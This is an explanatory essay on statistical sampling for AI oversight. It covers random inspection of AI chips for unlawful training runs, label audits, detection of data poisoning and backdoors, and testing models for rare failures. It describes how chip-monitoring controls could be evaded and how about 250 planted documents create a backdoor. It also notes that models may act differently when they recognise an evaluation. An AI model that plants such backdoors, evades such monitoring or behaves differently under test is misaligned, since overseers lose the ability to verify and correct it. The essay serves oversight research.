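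According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the laboratory can test a representative sample of a batch instead of every chip. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, and no entity based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo can control it. It also chooses what to test, which removes the main weakness of the Trial of the Pyx, where the Mint draws the coins. However, a representative sample need not be random.

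Sampling is sensible for this purpose because a chip's maximum performance comes mostly from its design, which all chips of one model share, so testing a few is enough to show whether the model exceeds a limit. The same sample would be weak evidence about tampering with individual chips. In a press release, BIS (2026) described the tests as verifying the product's "performance and security". If security includes the absence of altered chips, the numbers in the table above apply, and a small sample can rule out only widespread alteration.

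No test before export can show what a buyer will do with a chip, or who will use it over the internet. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other embargoed countries. To enforce rules about use, an inspector needs evidence of how a chip has been used.

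### Inspecting chips for past training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to obtain such evidence. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.) The aim is to enforce rules on large training runs, for instance that nobody may exceed a certain amount of computation without approval. Two governments could use the system to check on each other, or one government could use it to check on its own companies. It works as follows:

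1. A registry records the owner of every specialised AI chip from the factory onwards.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the model's weights in its memory, and records the hash of that copy.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the weights.
4. An inspector picks chips at random from the registry and examines them physically. The inspector confirms the serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the recorded hashes.
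5. For each hash, the developer must produce the saved weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. The inspector then checks whether that training broke the rules.

The physical examination is necessary because an owner has unlimited access to the chip, and software alone cannot guarantee that its records have not been falsified. Finding evidence of a forbidden run on one chip is enough to expose the run, however many other chips took part.

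The fifth step has its own sampling plan. Repeating an entire training run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only some segments. For each segment, the inspector starts from a saved version of the weights, trains on the data listed in the transcript, and checks that the result is close to the next saved version. Small irregularities in the hardware make an exact match impossible. To keep the developer's data and weights secret, Shavit suggests doing this on a separate cluster of computers that both sides trust.

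### How many inspections

Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is

**s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ/T**

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period;
- p is the desired probability of detecting the run (not, as earlier, a share of defective units);
- H is the number of arithmetic operations that makes a training run large;
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day;
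- T is the length of the training run in days;
- C is the number of chips the owner has;
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day;
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

This is the zero-failure formula, with a defective unit defined as a chip that took part in the run and saved a snapshot of it. A run of H operations over T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, or a share H/(aTC) of the owner's stock. Chips save snapshots at random times, so the chance that a chip saves at least one during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). Multiplying that share by this chance gives the share of defective units. The factor Tₘ/T spreads the inspections over the monitoring periods in the run.

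Suppose an owner has 1,000 H100s and uses some of them for a year to train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The inspector visits monthly and wants a 90% chance of detection.

1. The run takes 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and an H100 can perform 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the owner needs about ten chips for the year, or 1% of the stock.
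2. The chance that a chip saves a snapshot in a given month is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 95%.
3. The share of chips that would incriminate the owner is therefore about 0.95%.
4. Dividing ln 0.1 by ln(1 − 0.0095) gives 243 inspections a year, or about 20 a month.

(Shavit's caption gives 30 days as the length of the run, T, but the published figure follows only if 30 days is the monitoring period and the run lasts a year.)

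Shavit guarantees 90% detection only for runs of at least 2H operations, because a snapshot from the first H operations can't prove that the owner went on to exceed the limit. If that threshold is too lenient, Shavit suggests setting H at half the real limit.

The number of inspections rises in proportion to the owner's stock and falls in proportion to the size of the run:

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, owner has 1,000 | Owner has 100,000 | Owner has 10 million |
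|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion parameters (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla with a trillion parameters (projected) | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

Several owners may contribute chips to one run, so an international inspectorate would have to treat the world's chips as a single stock. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that the inspectorate would need about 232,000 inspections a year for a run of about 10²⁵ operations, or 2.3% of the chips. Faster chips make the task harder, because a run needs fewer of them. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the job would need about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which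 checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

A 90% chance of detection may be enough to deter violations. Shavit assumes that the owner will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply, and an owner this likely to be caught can hardly count on that.

### Whether the premises hold

The formula is sound, but its result can be trusted only as far as the registry, the records on the chips and the assumption that dangerous models need large training runs.

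Random inspections can show that a listed chip has disappeared from its owner's premises, but not that an unlisted one exists somewhere else. In 2023 Shavit noted that makers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips before any such system existed, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. The problem may have grown a great deal since. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a claim by analysts in 2026 that up to 1.5 million of Nvidia's chips had reached China despite the export controls. Their count may be wrong, but even 1% of it, or 15,000 chips, would matter. About 314 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a year at full efficiency, so 15,000 unlisted chips of that speed could complete more than 40 such runs in the same time.

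Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres and undeclared collections of chips as a separate problem from checking the declared ones. A clean result from Shavit's inspections would apply only to the registered chips, so other evidence would be needed to show that few chips are missing from the registry.

The records on the chips are an even weaker point. If a random half of the chips in a run had no usable record, the inspector could compensate by doubling the sample, from 243 to about 486 in the GPT-3 example. But chips of one model share their design and software, so a flaw that makes the records untrustworthy on one chip probably does so on all of them. The 232,000 inspections could then miss every violation. In sampling terms, inspection errors would have an intraclass correlation close to 1.

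Shavit acknowledges that nobody had a provably secure way to check a training transcript. The known methods relied on rules of thumb that other researchers had defeated. Nor could anyone reliably tell from a chip's activity whether it was training a model or doing other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those that owners submit to monitoring.

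Baker and colleagues came to a similar view two years later. They think chips' built-in security features could provide the most precise evidence, but they see unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges", and think insecure chips may have to be replaced. They conclude that, until much more research is done, a determined state could probably get round both these features and separate monitoring devices.

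Their remedy is to combine six kinds of evidence:

- security features in the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for instance, how much power a data centre uses;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Inspectors could use power sensors to estimate the total computing a site has done and compare it with the sum of its declared uses. This would audit the whole site rather than a sample of its chips. Some versions of these sensors could also work with chips that people already own, which avoids the wait for new hardware.

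The team describes the six layers as largely independent, and their combined detection rate depends heavily on that. If they were fully independent and each had an even chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose 98% of violations. The odds are probably worse for a hidden data centre, because nobody can attach a sensor to an unknown site. If only the last three layers could expose one, the figure would be 88%. Whistleblowers and interviews need little new technology, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

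Shavit's remaining premise is that the most dangerous models will continue to come from very large training runs on specialised chips. Detecting a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations among ten million H100s takes only about 6,000 inspections a year. But if better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the operations, detecting the run would take ten times as many inspections. A worldwide search for runs the size of GPT-3 would mean examining about a quarter of all chips every year.

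The method is impractical for small amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and Shavit leaves out consumer hardware, arguing that enforcing rules there would mean surveillance of people's own computers. Fine-tuning an existing model would often use too little computing for the method to be practical. The inspections also would not reveal who has copied a model's weights after training.

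## Sampling training data

Acceptance sampling works better for a training dataset than for a country's stock of AI chips, because the dataset's developer can freeze one version and give the inspector a complete list of its records. The frozen version is the lot, and a random sample from it can support a claim about the whole lot, whether the developer scraped the records from the web, bought them or paid people to write them.

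### An audit of labels

A *label* is the answer attached to a record, such as "tiger" for a photograph of a tiger. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied acceptance sampling to labels in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. They found few earlier projects that reported an error rate, and those that had checked only some of their labels didn't explain why they had checked that many. A small check gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. If 5% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, a check of 100 has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

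An audit can go like this:

1. The inspector writes down what counts as an error, including how to treat records with more than one defensible label.
2. The inspector draws records at random from the frozen batch.
3. Two people judge each record without seeing each other's answers, and a third decides the cases on which they disagree.
4. An expert re-examines a random part of the sample, including records on which the first two agreed. The inspector uses the result to correct the count for the judges' mistakes.
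5. The inspector accepts the batch if the corrected count doesn't exceed the acceptance number.

For batches of 1,000 labels, one of Klie and colleagues' plans checks a sample of 428 and accepts the batch if no more than 8 are found to be wrong. By the hypergeometric formula, it accepts 99.7% of batches with ten wrong labels and 5% of batches with thirty. The fourth step matters a great deal here because if the judges marked one correct label in 100 as wrong and nobody corrected for it, the plan would reject about half of the batches with ten wrong labels.

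The team also ran simulated audits of CoNLL 2003, a set of news sentences with labels for names. Labels within a sentence often depend on each other, so the team sampled whole sentences and counted a sentence as defective if any of its labels was wrong. About 6.4% of the sentences were defective, and the strict plans rejected the set almost every time. The single plan needed 585 sentences, while a sequential plan needed 92 on average.

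Defining an error can be the hardest step. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that human labellers fill gaps in the written rules through training and discussion, while a language model relies much more on the text. An apparent model error may therefore be a gap in the rules.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Developers score models on test sets, whose labels they usually take to be correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used ones. An algorithm first flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five paid online workers then judged each flagged label, or each one in a random sample where there were too many. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. These are four of the ten results:

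| Test set | Labels | Flagged | Wrong among those checked | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.15% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 of 1,310 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 of 5,440 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 | 10.1% |

The average over all ten was 3.3%. This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

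The true figure for ImageNet seems to be about twice as high. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 8.3% of images, the original label was not among the correct ones, and another 3.8% showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A looser definition of an error does not explain the gap, because the 2021 count included 597 images in which both the original label and another were correct, and Volkov and colleagues accept such labels.

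Even if all 2,916 errors from 2021 are among the roughly 6,000 found in 2026, about 7% of the unflagged labels were wrong. A careful check of 100 random unflagged labels would have found about seven errors and shown that the algorithm was missing many. Volkov and colleagues re-examined everything because they wanted to correct the labels, but 1,000 random images would have been enough to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points.

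### Models as judges

Language models now label much of the data used in AI and check many existing labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI auditor examined a test set of 1,047 medical calculations and flagged 279 labels (26.6%) as likely errors. Physicians reviewed seven of the flagged labels and agreed that all seven were wrong. If those seven were chosen at random, we can be 95% confident only that at least 65% of the flagged labels, or at least about 17% of the test set, were wrong.

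*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that pooling repeated judgments from one model can conceal uncertainty, because the judgments are correlated.

Humans and models can make up for each other's weaknesses. A small random sample that people have checked gives an unbiased but imprecise error rate, while a model can judge every record but makes systematic mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes methods that combine the two. The simplest version is

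**estimate = model's rate for the whole dataset + (humans' rate − model's rate) in the random sample**

Suppose a model marks 6% of a million labels as wrong. In a random sample of 1,000, people find 40 wrong labels and the model marks 55 as wrong. The estimated error rate is 6% + (4% − 5.5%), or 4.5%. If the people and the model disagree about 25 of the 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for the human checks alone.

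The items that humans check must come from the same random draw as the audit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that a model's error rates on a conveniently chosen set can differ from its error rates on the material being audited.

### A share of bad records, or any at all

A developer can often tolerate 1% of labels being wrong. Some standards, however, forbid a kind of record altogether, such as illegal images or documents planted to change a model's behaviour. Planting such documents is called *data poisoning*.

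For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every model had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination with three random seeds. The documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, which would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but otherwise behave normally. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

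Gibberish is one of the simplest behaviours to plant, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. A different backdoor, which made the model switch languages, slowly weakened with further training on clean text.

Later results are mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put 2,500 documents into 100 billion tokens and then trained the model further on clean data. For 1.4% of test prompts, the trigger still worked at least once in 32 attempts, but this was a single run. At higher doses, larger models were more susceptible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a competitor and found that larger models kept less of the effect after learning to follow instructions. So 250 is not a general threshold.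 But if the danger depends on the number of planted documents, limiting their share gives little protection.

As with altered chips, the inspector is looking for a fixed number of units. By the same formula, a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents requires a sample of about 1.2% of the corpus, or 12 million documents out of a billion. Reading them at a minute each would take one person about a hundred working years. A sample of 299 documents would include a poisoned one in only about one of every 13,000 audits. If the inspector recognises only half of the poisoned documents, the sample has to double to 24 million. Finding one shows that the corpus has been poisoned, but somebody still has to find the others.

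### Searching every record

A computer can check every record if auditors can specify what to look for. LAION-5B is a public list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

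Thiel searched for suspect records instead of drawing a random sample. According to a report by 404 Media, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the audit used LAION's own safety classifier to narrow down the records and then compared them with lists of known material. It found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. The researchers did not have to view the images, as Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains, but human judges would have had to view those in a random sample.

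LAION withdrew the dataset and searched all of it. It had already stored a hash of each image, so it could search without opening any links. It compared the hashes with 16.2 million from two child-protection organisations and with a list from Thiel, then removed 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the dataset (LAION, 2024).

The figure of 2,236 links, which LAION calls an upper bound, can only be one for material on the lists. At least 1,089 of the links matched only Thiel's list of 3,114 and none of the 16.2 million hashes, perhaps partly because an exact hash doesn't recognise a resized copy. A search against lists cannot show how much unknown material remains.

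Random sampling can measure what a search misses, as long as it misses a lot. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a similar dataset of 12.8 billion images. Its makers had run a face detector on every image so that the download program could blur the faces. The audit estimates that the detector missed real faces in at least 100 million images, and that at least 136,000 images show résumés. The number of random draws needed to find a single example varies enormously:

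| Records sought | Number | Share of dataset | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in ImageNet's test images | 6,000 | 12% | 24 |
| Unblurred faces in CommonPool | 100 million | 0.8% | 380 |
| Résumés in CommonPool | 136,000 | 0.001% | 280,000 |
| Links that LAION removed | 2,236 | 0.00004% | 7.8 million |
| Poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion | 250 | 0.000025% | 12 million |

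Hu and colleagues conclude that filters against poisoning need to catch nearly every planted document. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 planted documents would miss 250. No sample of practical size could confirm that a filter had done better, so Hu and colleagues also recommend checking a model's actions before they take effect.

### Drawing from every source

Bad records often cluster. An annotator who misunderstands a rule repeats the mistake, and a website with poor text may supply thousands of pages. Volkov and colleagues note that if their shared table defines a class wrongly, the error affects every image that contains that class. An inspector who checks many records from a few sources therefore has a small effective sample.

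A simple random draw from the whole dataset avoids this problem but can miss small sources. If one source supplies 0.1% of the records and all of them are bad, a random sample of 299 has only a 26% chance of including any. In *stratified sampling*, the inspector divides the lot into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. If each source is a stratum, drawing even one record from each would reveal the bad source.

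To estimate the overall share of bad records, the inspector weights each stratum's result by its share of the dataset, W:

**estimate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + ...**

**variance = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + ...**

Suppose 90% of the records come from a careful source with 1% bad, and 10% from a careless one with 30% bad, so 3.9% are bad overall. A simple random sample of 1,000 records has a standard error of 0.61 percentage points. Taking 660 from the careful source and 340 from the careless one reduces it to 0.43. A simple random sample would need about 2,000 records to match that. The inspector needs some idea beforehand of which source is worse, for instance from a small trial sample.

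A dataset can also be divided into strata by criteria other than source. *SynthAVE* (2026) grouped model-made labels for online shopping by whether several models agreed on them. The models agreed on 88.9% of the labels, of which an estimated 2.4% were wrong, and disagreed on 11.1%, of which 66.8% were wrong. Weighted by group size, the estimated error rate for all the labels was 9.5%. An expert then reviewed all the disputed labels, which lowered the estimate to 2.1%, assuming the expert made no mistakes.

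Stratification offers less protection against deliberate planting, since the culprit can spread documents over many sources.

### Datasets that grow, and datasets that models write

A certificate for a frozen version doesn't cover later additions. If a dataset of a billion records passes with less than 1% bad and the developer adds 100 million more, up to 10% of the enlarged dataset could be bad. The inspector can keep the old result and sample the additions as a new lot. The quality of earlier additions doesn't reliably predict the quality of later ones, because the web changes and, as Graf and colleagues show, outsiders can put text on pages that developers later collect.

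A dataset of links can change even if nobody edits the list, because a website's owner can replace an image. Users can discard any image that no longer matches the hash LAION stored for it.

A finished batch of model-written records is still a fixed lot, so a random sample supports the same claim about it. But with a model, the developer can replace a rejected batch almost for free. Suppose a model gets 3% of labels wrong, independently, and the inspector uses the plan of checking 428 of a batch's 1,000 labels and allowing up to eight errors. About one batch in ten will pass, so a developer who keeps generating new batches will probably have one accepted within seven attempts. By Mood's theorem, the 572 unchecked labels in that batch will still have an average error rate of 3%. A certificate for generated data should therefore state how many batches the developer discarded first.

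## Sampling a model's outputs for rare failures

An inspector can't list the outputs a model will give after its release, as they could the items in a frozen dataset. The lot is the intended use, meaning all the requests that users will send over some period, and an inspector who tests before release has to sample from something that resembles it. The unit is one response or, for a model that works through long tasks with tools, one whole task, called an *episode*. The choice of unit affects the failure rate. If each step of a task independently goes wrong once in a million times, a task of 1,000 steps goes wrong about once in 1,000 times.

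### One failure in a million

By the rule of three, excluding a failure rate above one in a million takes about 3 million independent tests without a failure. At a tenth of a cent each, the outputs would cost only $3,000 to generate. But judging them at a minute each would take one person about 25 working years, so in practice another model does most of the grading.

A model exactly at that limit would still produce about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. If a developer wants at most a 5% chance of even one failure in a billion uses, the failure rate must be below about one in 20 billion. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 58 billion tests without a failure. At any scale, meeting this standard requires testing about 58 times as many outputs as users will ever request.

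### The argument from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test with reasonable risks takes longer. In one example, the test ends at the third failure. It has a 5% chance of rejecting a good system (the producer's risk) and about a 1% chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often as allowed (the consumer's risk). Testing a good system this way would take 342 years on average, even with 10,000 copies.

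They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to remove bugs one by one and extrapolate the improvement. In a program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Confirming that versions fail independently at very low failure rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

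AI safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a model's safety training and a separate filter each miss one harmful request in 1,000. Together they miss one in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated, but an unusual wording may get past both.

The argument does not apply when a system can be tested much faster than it is used, an exception that is important for AI. A flight controller handles perhaps ten inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could not run it much faster. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test, could meet the same requirement after 1.3 years of testing. Evaluators can run many copies of a language model at once, so counting failures is a feasible way to verify a limit of one failure in a million responses, but not one in 20 billion.

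### A certificate with a permitted failure rate

Aviation rules specify an acceptable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that no major set of AI rules specifies one or a way to check it, and proposes a two-stage certificate.

In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the highest failure probability it will accept, and ε, the range of input variation within which the system must behave consistently. ε might cover glare and sensor noise for a camera, or changes of wording for a language model. The authority needs the developer's help to set ε, but Levy and Perl regard δ as a value judgment that engineers can't make for everyone else.

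In the second stage, the developer tests the system without needing to look inside it:

1. The developer draws random inputs from one category, such as images containing a pedestrian, and keeps those that the system classifies correctly.
2. For each input, the developer generates many randomly altered versions within ε.
3. For each version, the developer records the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer.
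4. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after rescaling them.
5. From that distribution, the developer calculates how often a wrong answer would cross a set confidence threshold.
6. The developer averages the results over all the inputs and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the total is no more than δ.

This is a variables plan, like measuring 21 units instead of counting defects in 144. The developer measures how close the system comes to failing and relies on the shape of the distribution to estimate how often it will fail.

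The evidence for the method comes from tests with moderate failure rates. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for normality, which removes the formal guarantee. Even so, two estimates of robustness were 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. That is accurate enough when 5 or 6% of inputs cause failures, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a failure limit of one in a billion.

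Levy and Perl set the permitted risk at one in a billion per hour for their case study, an automatic braking system for cars. They divide that risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. They report no number of images and no measured failure rate, so the study illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that any system can pass.

A real system would have great difficulty passing, because of the margin of error in the sixth step. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average of any n independent results between 0 and 1. For a margin of t and a risk α of being wrong, it requires

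**n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)**

With t at one in a billion and α at 1%, n is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. Counting failures and finding none would support the same claim with 4.6 × 10⁹ tests, 500 million times fewer. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it allows for results that vary as much as possible, whereas results that are nearly all zero vary very little. The limit is also per hour, while the test is per image. If the camera takes ten images a second and any misread image counts as a failure, one failure in a billion hours means one in 36 trillion images.

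A developer could fix both problems with a better bound and a conversion of units. Other limits are part of the design. The certificate doesn't cover images that the system misreads even without alteration, inputs outside ε, or deliberate attacks. Random alterations can also miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly. The first stage is the more useful part of the proposal because it forces an authority to state publicly how many failures it will accept. Anyone can then retest the system later against the same δ and ε.

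### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless car testing is the best-documented attempt to demonstrate a low failure rate through use. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, starts from the American traffic death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

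Even a safe fleet would often fail this test. One with half the human death rate would complete 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without one to show that it matches the reported human injury rate.

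Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but the company doesn't use it to make a claim about deaths alone, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant comparison. It counts deaths together with serious injuries. (A single death would raise the distance needed for Kalra and Paddock's claim to about 435 million miles.)

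For more common crashes the evidence is strong:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain a difference between 3 and 58. The comparison depends on Waymo's choice of human benchmark. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive and, in the second row, for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in that row would still be about 74%. The results apply only to surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few miles on freeways.

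Waymo pools miles from all its software releases. The total accurately describes the fleet's past record, however much the releases differ. But using it to judge the current release assumes that this release is at least as safe as the earlier ones were on average. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it assesses each release separately before deployment.

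A new release can soon provide some evidence about its own safety. Human drivers would have about two serious crashes in 10 million miles, so a release no safer than they are would have none about 12% of the time. About 14 million miles without a serious crash would show with 95% confidence that the release is safer than human drivers. Waymo (2026) had reported about 220 million miles up to the end of March, and the fleet was adding roughly 50 million a quarter, so it could cover 14 million in less than a month. A large deterioration would show up sooner in injury crashes of all kinds, because human drivers would have about 38 in 10 million miles and Waymo would have about seven at its earlier rate. No single release is likely to drive far enough to make a similar comparison for deaths.

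The reductions for the miles up to the end of March, 94% and 82%, were nearly the same as those up to the end of June. This is only weak evidence about the newest software, because about four-fifths of the miles are in both analyses.

### Tests that differ from use

Waymo's miles come from real use, but an evaluator who tests a language model before release has to assemble the requests. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in answer to one in 1,000 questions about drug doses, and these questions make up 1% of real requests but only 0.01% of the test set. The failure rate in real use would be one in 100,000, ten times a limit of one in a million. But only 300 of the 3 million tests would be about drug doses, and there would be a 74% chance that none of them revealed a failure.

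The wording of a request can matter as much as its subject. Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20% of the time. Models that recognise an evaluation may also behave differently in tests than in use. A developer can draw test requests from past use, as OpenAI did with its replays, but people may ask a more capable model for different things.

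### Related questions

The 3 million tests must also be independent, but evaluation questions often come in groups. If several questions concern the same passage of text, a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, treats an evaluation's questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The usual standard error assumes that the questions were drawn independently. For each pair of questions in the same group, Miller's correction multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average and adds the product to the variance.

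Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three well-known tests. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Corrected error ÷ usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
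| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

The largest test thus gives much less information than the second largest. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is a more extreme case. About 45 of its questions come from each rule, and the intraclass correlation is about 0.9. The full set gives only as much information as about 130 independent questions, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Three leading models that scored within a point of each other are therefore statistically indistinguishable. The correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the corrected error estimates then tend to be too small, and that some benchmarks draw most of their questions from only two to ten sources.

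When failures are rare, grouping tests around the same prompts makes a clean result more likely, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out. An evaluator could run 3 million tests by sending 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each. If all the answers were harmless, those 1,000 prompts would be very safe, but up to about 0.3% of all prompts could still cause failures. Using 120,000 prompts with 25 rewordings each is better. But if rewording a prompt never changes the result, up to about one in 40,000 prompts could still cause failures after a clean result.

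### Mistakes by the grader

A grader that wrongly flags one good output in 10,000 would flag about 300 of the 3 million, few enough for people to check by hand. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because if the grader always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

Adding AI graders helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families, mainly on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel was worth about two independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

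### Users who look for failures

A failure rate for ordinary use applies only if users aren't trying to make the model fail. An attacker can repeat a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of getting at least one. If an attacker finds a prompt that always works and publishes it, a request that was one in a billion during testing may arrive thousands of times a day. The lot of requests is then different from the one that was sampled, so the certified rate no longer applies, even if the original test was sound.

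### What an average hides

The 1,000 failures in a billion uses may not be spread evenly. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from someone in a medical emergency, and the model gives dangerous advice in response to one in ten of those requests. If it never fails otherwise, its overall failure rate is one in a million, but all 1,000 failures occur among the 10,000 emergency requests.

Because the overall rate is so low, an evaluator who samples from all requests needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing one of these failures, compared with 29 when sampling only from medical emergencies. Testing each important group separately is therefore fairer to its members and takes far fewer tests, provided someone has thought of the group in advance.

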